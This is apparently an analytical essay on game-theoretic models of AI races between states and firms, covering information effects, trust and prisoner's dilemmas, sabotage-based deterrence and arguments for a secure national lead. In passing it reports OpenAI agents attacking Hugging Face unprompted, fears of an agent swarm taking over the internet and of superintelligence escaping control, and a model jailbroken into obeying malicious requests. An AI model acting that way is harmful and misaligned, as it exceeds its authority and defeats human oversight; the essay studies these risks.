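Knowing a rival's capability makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer, so the average effect depends on how common close races are. As capability matters more, a team that knows only its own capability has less reason to take risks, but two strong teams can still turn out to be closely matched. With two teams at full enmity, raising µ, the importance of capability, from 3 to 6 cuts the risk from 15 to 4 per cent if teams know only their own capability, and from 30 to 16 per cent if they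 know both.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams should share information when enmity is low and capability matters little, and otherwise perhaps keep it to themselves. They warned, however, that secrecy makes trust harder to build. In 2013 they thought AI groups were close to the no-information case, because the groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That is less true now that public tests rank each new model within weeks.

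### What changes when luck matters

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, treat the teams as two states and let luck affect the result. State 1's chance of winning is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where k₁ and k₂ are the two scores, m is what they call decisiveness, and e here is the mathematical constant 2.718. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A score lead of 0.3 gives a 57 per cent chance of winning at m = 1 and 86 per cent at m = 6. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the 2013 one.

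Luck weakens the incentive to drop precautions, since doing so no longer guarantees victory. It also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is dangerous. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, where luck matters more, it is safer. When both states can see that the race is close, they restore their precautions quickly as luck comes to matter more, while a state that knows only that it is weak changes its behaviour more slowly.

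The history of the atomic bomb somewhat supports the point about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942, the American and British governments could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. Secrecy and spending increased together, and the Americans kept working on the bomb.

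Their cases about information are weaker. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that the space race was close, and they launched their own satellite four months later, after one failed attempt. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from 1979 without setting off a race with its rivals. Both cases fit the theory that public knowledge of a close race is dangerous, but the theory is about how much care states take, and the cases mostly show how hard states competed.

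### When catching up makes a state safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that gain knowledge of a technology in steps, at random. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches full knowledge can deploy without risk.

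This reverses one lesson of the 2013 model. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance, a race with a gap is more dangerous than a tie. The laggard gambles on a version it barely understands. Once it has caught up, it can get the same performance from a version it knows well, so it takes less risk. If enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance, it waits, and the danger rises when it draws level.

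In this model, unlike in the 2013 model, the knowledge that makes AI more powerful also helps developers control it. This better describes a state that does its own research. It is less clear that it fits a developer that catches up by training on the answers of a rival's AI, since copying may transfer abilities without much understanding of how to control them.

Stafford and colleagues also find that improving safety can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version when its risk of disaster is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent the laggard holds off, and above 20 per cent the leader does too. Safety research that lowers the risk of each attempt from 21 per cent to just under 17 therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. When states are already deploying their riskiest versions, any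 safety improvement helps.

### How close the finish seems

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of 100 developers who copy whichever strategies earn the most, rather than calculating carefully. Some always follow safety procedures, some never do, and some start safely and then do whatever their opponent did in the previous round.

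Suppose that the prize is close, and that skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but carries a probability p of a disaster in which it loses everything. Two unsafe developers share the prize, as two safe ones would, but get it 1.5 times sooner and keep it with probability 1 − p. They do better than two safe developers only if p is below 33 per cent. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize unless disaster strikes. Averaged over both kinds of opponent, an unsafe developer earns 4.5 × (1 − p) times as much as a safe one, so safe behaviour spreads only if p is above 78 per cent.

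When the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent, all developers would be better off if everyone were safe, yet the unsafe strategy takes over. At a risk of 75 per cent, unsafe developers make up 81 per cent of the simulated population. Copying an opponent's last move doesn't help, because one safe round is enough to lose the race. When the prize is far away, the gains from each round matter more than winning, and copying limits unsafe behaviour even if monitors catch little of it. These thresholds are based only on the developers' own gains and losses, and the public would have no reason to accept a 33 per cent risk.

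Han and colleagues infer that announcing that AGI is imminent could itself reduce safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a similar view through decisiveness. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built widens the range of conditions in which states prefer to pause. The three models are built quite differently, so their agreement is some evidence for this view.

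### Knowing what a rival is doing

The 2013 result concerns knowledge of a rival's strength. Two models from 2026 concern knowledge of its conduct, and there information usually helps.

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance until they choose to stop for good. If each sees at once when the other stops, the race cannot go beyond a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If each takes long enough to detect that the other has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. But when the firms only partly trust each other to be rational, faster detection can make each more willing to wait for the other to stop first. This destroys an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately, although even faster detection restores it.

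*Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms change speed at any time while safety research advances at its own fixed pace, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant, λ, whenever capability is ahead of safety. Racing is then the best reply to a racing rival if

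λ < (1 − g)α

Both firms would be better off keeping pace with safety if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, both conditions hold when λ is between 0.5 and 1. In that range, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. When λ is below 0.5, firms that start level cannot sustain lasting restraint in an equilibrium of this kind. Faster safety research reduces the danger directly and also makes restraint easier to sustain, because it lowers both thresholds. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and they would restrain themselves at lower risks if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

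The US and Chinese governments may learn from a published benchmark score that the other country is close enough to overtake them, whereas an inspector's report that the other's data centre is idle shows them that holding back has not left them exposed.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The values for enmity and decisiveness in these models don't come from data, so the percentages show the direction of an effect and are not forecasts. The direction can also depend on what a model leaves out.

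Assuming a single winner can overstate the danger, because enmity falls if second place is tolerable. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states building a new fighter jet therefore have little reason to take extreme risks, even against a bitter rival. But the assumption also allows only one chance of disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as well, each state benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. If both sides' precautions count equally, the no-information safety level in the two-team case above falls from 0.75 to 0.375, and the risk rises from 25 to 62.5 per cent.

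Treating each country as one team is also doubtful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may add more players to the real race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the same resources among more firms raises the risk, as the 2013 model mostly does. In a large enough market, the firms in the 2026 model race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A country whose government left a dozen competing laboratories alone would be closer to the five-team rows of the table than to the two-team rows.

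In all of these models, safety work slows development, and some conclusions follow almost directly from that. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines each country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and assumes that work on alignment (making AI do what people intend) slows capability. Competition then pushes safety below the best level for the world, but only because the formula gives a country no reason to fear a disaster, so the result restates the worry without testing it. The formula also leaves out safety work that helps sell an AI model.

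How much safety precautions slow development matters more than whether they slow it at all. In the 2013 model with full information, suppose one unit of capability represents the time that full precautions would take. If they take two months and everyone knows the leader is six months ahead, the laggard cannot win even by skipping all precautions, so the leader can take all of them and still win. If they take a year, the same lead is only half a unit, and at full enmity the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. An American lead of about six months could therefore be ample or badly inadequate, depending on how long full precautions would take for superintelligence, which nobody has measured.

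The results depend less on the assumption that a disaster would be shared. Stafford and colleagues get the same main results when the harm falls only on the state that deploys the technology, since the temptation to win first remains. As in Castle Bravissimo, the outcome depends on how bad each side thinks a disaster would be compared with losing. Roussel and colleagues explicitly allow catastrophe to be worse than defeat, and they find that racing can then stop being in a state's interest. The older model can express much of this as lower enmity. If a win is worth 1, a loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, then enmity on the 2013 scale is W/(1 + C). A state that thinks the winner takes everything (W = 1), but that a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as a win is good, has an enmity of only 0.1. Roussel and colleagues depart further from the older model by giving states just two options, a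 complete pause or a race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, so states choose whether to restrain themselves at all rather than how much care to take.

Rivals may not share that view of catastrophe. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that even a state that strongly fears a disaster takes less care when its rival fears it less. The 2013 model also excludes enmity above 1, so it cannot represent a government that would rather risk everyone's destruction than see its rival win.

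In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, teams choose once, simultaneously, and cannot make promises, offer payments or respond to each other's moves. This is the model's least realistic feature when applied to two governments that talk to each other. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that agreements could move teams away from the equilibrium but do not model how. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the American and Chinese path to AGI as a series of interactions, which is closer to how states behave.

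## What kind of coordination problem do rival states face?

Talking and watching each other may be enough to get two rival governments to hold back if each would do so once it was certain that the other was holding back. A government that would instead take the chance to win needs some other reason to stop.

### The trust dilemma

In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. The invented numbers below show how much each outcome is worth to each side, with side A's value first.

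| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing alone is worth less to a state than mutual restraint because the winner also faces the dangers of its own rushed work. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both sides restrain themselves and one in which both race, since neither side gains by switching alone. Both sides prefer the first. The game is also called the stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau that the encyclopedia article *Stag hunt* recounts. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, either can catch a hare alone, and each must choose without knowing the other's choice.

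Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will restrain. Restraint is then worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint pays only if

4p ≥ 2 + p, so p ≥ 2/3

Two governments that are each 60 per cent confident in the other will both race, although both wanted a deal.

The threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only one who stopped. If that outcome were worth −4 instead of 0, because it meant subjugation, each side would need to be 86 per cent sure that the other would stop too. If it were worth 1, because the side that stopped would notice in time to start again, 50 per cent would be enough. So a government can make restraint more attractive to itself by making sure it could recover from a betrayal, even if it trusts its rival no more than before.

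### The prisoner's dilemma

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the winner expects to dominate and thinks the danger small.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would serve less time if they both stayed silent than if they both confessed.

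Reassurance cannot solve this problem, because A would race even if it were certain that B would restrain. The values have to change, and one way to change them is to penalize racing. If a side that races always loses f, restraint is worthwhile when p is at least 2 − f. A penalty of 1.5 turns the game into a trust dilemma in which even odds are enough, and a penalty above 2 makes restraint the better choice whatever the other side does. If a violator has only an even chance of incurring the penalty, the penalty must be twice as large to have the same effect. The two sides could also make mutual restraint more valuable, for instance by sharing the benefits of AI. If it were worth 6, restraint would be worthwhile whenever p was at least two-thirds, as in the first game.

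Repeated interaction can take the place of an outside enforcer. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) discusses reciprocity, in which each side cooperates as long as the other does, and the need to tell cooperation from cheating. With the values in the second table, a state that cheats gains 1 in the first round and then loses 2 in every later round if the other side responds by racing for good. Restraint can therefore last if there is always at least a one in three chance of another round. If the state can gain from cheating for two rounds before the other side notices, that chance has to be at least 58 per cent. This remedy is hard to apply to an AI race, because a government that expects a single violation to settle the contest doesn't expect later rounds in which it could be punished.

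Governments also have to guess which game the other is playing. Suppose A has the values in the first table but thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B has those in the second. A then puts the chance that B will race at 40 per cent or more, which is enough to make A race. B sees A racing and concludes that A wanted to win all along. People disagree about which table fits a race to superintelligence, but a trust dilemma can produce the same behaviour as a prisoner's dilemma if each side misreads the other.

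### Why defensive steps can look like threats

Governments often judge a rival's intentions by its preparations, which can mislead them. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, described how steps that make one state more secure tend to make others less so. A model that can find flaws in a country's own networks can usually find flaws in a rival's too. The rival can see what the model can do but not what it is for, so it builds its own, and the first country takes this as a sign of hostility.

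Jervis argued that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. AI meets the first condition fairly well, at least on land. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground, which better targeting makes more dangerous. He adds that commanders who suspect a rival has penetrated their computer systems will be less confident about starting any complex operation. But if one side alone could find every intruder in its own systems while disabling the other's communications, it could attack with much more confidence, at least for a while.

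AI does badly on the second count because it has both civilian and military uses. In the same volume, Vaynman and Volpe propose a partial remedy, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on features to set military AI apart, such as distinct hardware or safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, including access to government contracts. The cartel could calm fears about drones and other weapons, but it would do less to calm fears about superintelligence, where the feared advantage comes from the general model itself, before anyone has put it into a weapon.

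### Why a declining power may act early

War is so destructive that two rational governments should nearly always be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) gives two main reasons they may fail to. The first is that each government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has reasons to bluff. The second is a commitment problem, in which a fair settlement exists but one side would later have both the power and the incentive to break it.

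Suppose that two states share benefits worth 100 a year for ten years. A war would do each of them damage worth 100 and give the winner all the remaining benefits. Today each has an even chance of winning, so fighting now is worth 500 − 100 = 400 to each. Both would prefer an equal split, which would give each 500. Next year, however, one of them will have a 90 per cent chance of winning. War over the remaining nine years will then be worth 810 − 100 = 710 to the rising state, so it will accept no less than that. The declining state can get at most 190 from those years, plus at most 100 from this one. Since 290 is less than 400, it does better to fight now. The rising state would gain by promising an equal split for all ten years, but nothing would force it to keep the promise.

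A smaller shift makes peace possible again. If the rising state's chance of winning were to reach only 60 per cent, the declining state could get as much as 560 by waiting. Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism lies behind preventive wars, attacks that exploit a first-strike advantage, and conflicts over assets that affect future bargaining power. Advanced chips are such an asset, because a country that gives some of them up in a deal has less bargaining power when the other side demands more.

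The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's explanations for war to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and treats the commitment problem as the more dangerous. If superintelligence brought overwhelming power, the leading country could sincerely promise to share the benefits but could not bind its future leaders to that promise. Its rival might then prefer to act while it still could.

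Fearon himself doubts that AI will shift power this much between nuclear-armed states. He points out that North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He says nuclear weapons turn a war between great powers from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. In the example above, raising the cost of war from 100 to 400 removes the declining state's reason to attack, even with the large shift in power.

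A government that doesn't accept Fearon's argument may still attack, so Karl Mueller, also writing in that volume, advises the country leading an AI race not to oversell what its technology will do. That advice is hard to follow for a country whose AI companies raise money by making large claims. Mueller also notes that China might not want to attack American AI projects. If its leaders expect to copy American advances and put them to better use, they have more to gain from spying on the laboratories than from wrecking them.

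### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts from the commitment problem and tries to make it less dangerous. Since no great power would trust a rival with sole control of superintelligence, they expect states to sabotage any project that seems close to achieving it. This could range from covertly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre. If every government expects such sabotage, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the name for the Cold War's nuclear standoff.

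Under the proposal, governments would make these threats more orderly by explaining in advance what they would do at each stage, building data centres far from cities, and letting each other see some of what happens inside. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, emphasise that MAIM works by pre-emption, like American action against Iran's nuclear programme, rather than retaliation. They expect it to hold only for some years, until states can reach a verifiable agreement.

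The threat would work by changing the values in the second table. If sabotage has an even chance of success, and success puts both sides back at 2, as if both had raced, then racing alone is worth 3.5 on average. That is less than the 4 from mutual restraint, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. But the side that restrained gains only 1 on average by attempting the sabotage. It will carry out its threat only if the expected harm to it from a wider war is less than this gain, and the threat fails if the racing side doubts that it would follow through.

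#### Where is the line?

AI improves gradually, so there may be no single event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a leader could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AIs develops the next generation of AI without human researchers. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying what would qualify, and nobody has taken down the US power grid.

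Their line is clearer than a term such as AGI, but companies automate research gradually, and a laboratory that keeps a few humans in the process could claim not to have crossed the line. Rivals may also have too little time to act. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis argues that deterrence needs a level of progress that rivals can both detect and stop. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he fears that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. They answer that most projections give months or years, and that if the time proves too short, better monitoring would let governments agree on an earlier line.

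#### Could a rival see it?

Satellites can find large data centres, but they cannot show what the computers inside are doing. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), describes two ways a state could misjudge a rival. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack for no reason. Or it might watch the chips and miss a new algorithm that made them far more productive. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior US officials in this way in January 2025.

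False alarms would probably outnumber real ones even with good intelligence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival has a 2 per cent chance of making a bid for dominance in a given year. Spies would detect a real bid 90 per cent of the time, but would also report a bid in 10 per cent of the years without one. Only about 16 per cent of alarms would then be genuine. A government that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking a project that was not a bid for dominance, but waiting for confirmation might take too long. Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first for fear of a breakthrough.

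Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, and that MAIM at least adds transparency and communication. They are right that fear and poor information don't come from their proposal. But a declared policy of sabotage makes a false alarm more dangerous, because officials have already prepared the attack and promised to carry it out. Transparency would reduce such mistakes, but spies who can see how close a laboratory is to a breakthrough may also be able to steal it.

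#### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would attack an American data centre, because a nuclear-armed country might retaliate. They cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat to show that vague lines can deter. But if that threat deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on data centres, in which case MAIM fails because its threat of sabotage isn't credible.

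Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier projects are much more fragile than this suggests, because they depend on huge data centres that are hard to hide, poorly protected secrets and a few suppliers of advanced chips. Sabotage might therefore delay a country's most advanced project by months without destroying its whole AI industry. A defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that stealing a model's weights is also a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two sides. Theft would avoid explosions, but it would also give a second government a dangerous model.

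Another objection is that the threat gives a determined racer no reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja quote analysts at the research organisation RAND, who argue that halting a programme voluntarily leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the racer might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence would still be useful, because the racer would have to spend heavily on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions to rivals. But that refusal would also bring them closer to a fight. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage, rivals would have only missile strikes left to threaten.

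#### Exposed or protected?

Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear peace rested on each side's inability to disarm the other with a first strike, whereas under MAIM both sides are permanently ready to strike first. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, closely monitor each other's progress, avoid falling far behind, and protect their infrastructure well enough that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

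Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and his plan depends on this. Power would then shift slowly, and the commitment problem would be mild. If recursive self-improvement instead gave one country a sudden leap, a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep just when it mattered most. Hendrycks and Khoja's plan depends on expecting such a leap, and it looks needlessly dangerous if progress stays gradual.

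The two plans also give opposite advice about data centres. Mazarr would disperse, conceal and harden them. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because MAIM needs each side's projects to stay visible and vulnerable. Mueller's earlier essay observes that most measures to protect an AI industry add little offensive power, so they shouldn't frighten a rival much. That holds if the rival fears an attack from the data centre's owner. But to a rival that fears the AI being built inside, hardening looks like preparation for a bid for dominance, and that rival may strike before the work is finished.

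## Would a secure lead for one country be safer than mutual restraint?

Threatening a rival's data centres and protecting one's own are both ways of living with a close competitor. Many American officials and AI executives would rather not have one. They argue that a large lead would let a country be careful in a way it couldn't if its rival were level with it.

### The case for keeping ahead

Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the argument for a secure lead in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his claim that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". In November 2024, the commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

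US officials have since talked mostly about winning. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

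Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is the most developed recent argument for a secure lead, though the company has a commercial stake in it. The paper argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and blocking distillation. China would then not match a major American model from 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

That delay would give defenders time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, and the Firefox browser's developers then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to attack American infrastructure.

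Anthropic also expects a close race to lead companies to skip tests and governments to delay regulation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were neck and neck at every stage, basically nothing would stop either from continuing. Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model gives this some support, at least when the teams know each other's strength.

A Chinese victory would also give the strongest models to developers with a weaker safety record. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But these developers were behind at the time, which may partly explain their record. In the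 2013 model, weaker teams take less care when each team knows only its own strength.

The remaining arguments for a US lead are political. Repressive governments have always needed many people willing to watch and punish others, and Anthropic fears that powerful AI will remove that limit. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance. Anthropic also expects a large lead to give the United States leverage over China on AI governance and trade, and says safety talks are most likely to succeed if the United States negotiates from that position.

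### A slowdown limited by the lead

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow down, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

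Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do at once. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei would let companies keep training models but wants them to take enough time to make each one safe, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

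The same essay calls a Chinese lead a "grave danger for the United States and the world", partly because China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies. So Amodei says companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, as reported in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026).

At present that limit is tight. If China keeps to the pace that American companies would otherwise have kept, a six-month lead lets the Americans work at half speed for a year before China catches up. That gains them six months, half of the shorter period that Amodei hopes for. To gain more, the United States would first have to widen its lead, so the slowdown depends partly on the chip controls that he also asks for. Those controls may widen the lead too late, because Anthropic's goal of a 12-to-24-month lead is for 2028, and the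 swarm that Amodei fears could arrive in 2027.

The Americans might have somewhat more time than this sum suggests, because Chinese developers would have less to distil if American companies released less.

### The objection from second place

China's commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan (2026) observes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated an executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. The state newspaper Global Times gathered three Chinese researchers to make a similar case. One, Xiang Ligang, said Amodei accepts that slowing AI would eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants restrictions on chips, computing power and models that would widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source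 models.

China has an obvious interest in making this objection, but it has merit. Under Amodei's plan, China would be asked to cooperate while the United States worked to keep it in second place. It would have to trust a much stronger United States to keep its promises later, which is the commitment problem that Fearon described. A larger lead may give Washington more to bargain with but also make its promises harder to believe. If Washington relaxes its chip controls in exchange for Chinese restraint, it gives up part of the lead that was supposed to make a careful slowdown possible.

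The general argument that a secure lead makes a country careful would also justify China in seeking one. Amodei and Anthropic avoid this conclusion by arguing that democratic governments would be safer with such power. Much of their case therefore depends on what the winner would do after winning, and Katzke and Futerman's criticism is strongest on that point.

### What the winner would have to survive

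Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions of those who want to race, which are that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. For the advantage to be decisive, AI has to improve in a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It also has to make a nuclear-armed enemy unable to retaliate. They argue that if all this is true, a state that races must get past three barriers, each of which is a reason to cooperate instead.

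A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent to the leader's superintelligence has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes building it. The leader can avoid this danger only if the rival has not noticed what superintelligence means, does not know about the project, or believes it can still win. In the first case, there is no race. The second is unlikely because the data centres, power use and supply chains would be hard to hide. In the third, the race is close and the leader has no spare time for safety. So a lead long enough to allow caution may also be long enough to provoke an attack. Bauschard similarly warns that China could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its time to act is running out.

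If China can steal American research, it can keep pace and the United States loses its lead. But if it can't steal the research, it has more reason to use force.

If an AI that could defeat any army escaped human control, no army could stop it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that it is more likely if the racers' own assumptions are true. Methods that control today's models may fail on far more capable ones, and a sudden leap in capability leaves little time to develop new methods. Competition also draws people and compute away from that work.

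The few people who controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, as well as over other countries. A coup now needs soldiers who will obey illegal orders, but AI might remove that need. Anthropic's warning that AI will free authoritarian rulers from their dependence on human enforcers therefore applies to the United States as well as China. A race makes the danger worse because a project that has to be fast and secret escapes most public oversight.

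All three barriers depend on the lead being decisive. They are much weaker for a country that wants better cyber defences or a larger share of the market, and Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Anthropic describes a continuing contest with no finish line. But a lead that is not decisive also justifies taking less risk to get it. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser, China has less reason to attack an American project, and the United States has less reason to fear a Chinese one.

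### How much trust would restraint need?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. If the mixed outcomes are read in the order that a trust dilemma requires, racing alone is worth 2, and being the only one to hold back is worth 0. With p as the chance that the rival holds back, restraint pays when

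10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p), so p ≥ 1/9

A state should hold back even if it thinks its rival is only 12 per cent likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman infer that an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect. The threshold is this low only if holding back alone is barely worse than a race. If holding back alone meant subjugation, with a payoff of −10, the threshold would rise to 58 per cent.

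Another example in the same paper is much less hopeful. The United States puts the risk of losing control of superintelligence at 10 per cent if it builds it. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China builds superintelligence, which the United States considers as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds. If a controlled American superintelligence is worth no more than the present peace, and building first reliably stops China, the United States should hold back only when it is at least 90 per cent sure that China will too.

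This second example leaves out war. Suppose racing also brings a 15 per cent chance (an invented figure) of a war as bad as the other two disasters. The total risk of racing is then 1 − (0.90 × 0.85), or 23.5 per cent, and restraint becomes the better choice. The conclusion that racing is self-defeating therefore depends on adding up the dangers. A government that worries only about losing control, and thinks that unlikely, can accept the framework and still race.

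### When one side thinks the technology is safe

Under the same assumptions, disagreement about the danger can quickly eliminate the trust dilemma. Suppose the risk of losing control is r, and safe victory is worth v times as much as the present peace. Against a rival that is certain to hold back, racing is worth (1 − r)v and restraint is worth 1, so a state still races if v is greater than 1/(1 − r).

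| Risk of losing control, in the state's own estimate | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint, if victory is worth no more than peace | How much better than peace victory must be before the state races regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 99 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 90 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 100 per cent |

A state that thinks the risk is 1 per cent will race even against a rival it trusts completely if it has a slight preference for winning. It is then in a prisoner's dilemma, and the other state can't safely hold back alone, however much it fears the technology. Inspections don't help here, because the confident state would race even if it knew that its rival had stopped.

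Penalties, shared benefits or evidence of danger could change a state's mind. Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) argues that China and sceptics both need to become properly scared of AI. Washington may need as much persuading as Beijing, since a Treasury secretary who calls China getting ahead the biggest risk is ranking the technology's own dangers lower. Some people who build AI rate those dangers much higher. Smith quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Even at 10 per cent, in this simple model, a state would need to be 90 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

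### Would a leader spend its lead on caution?

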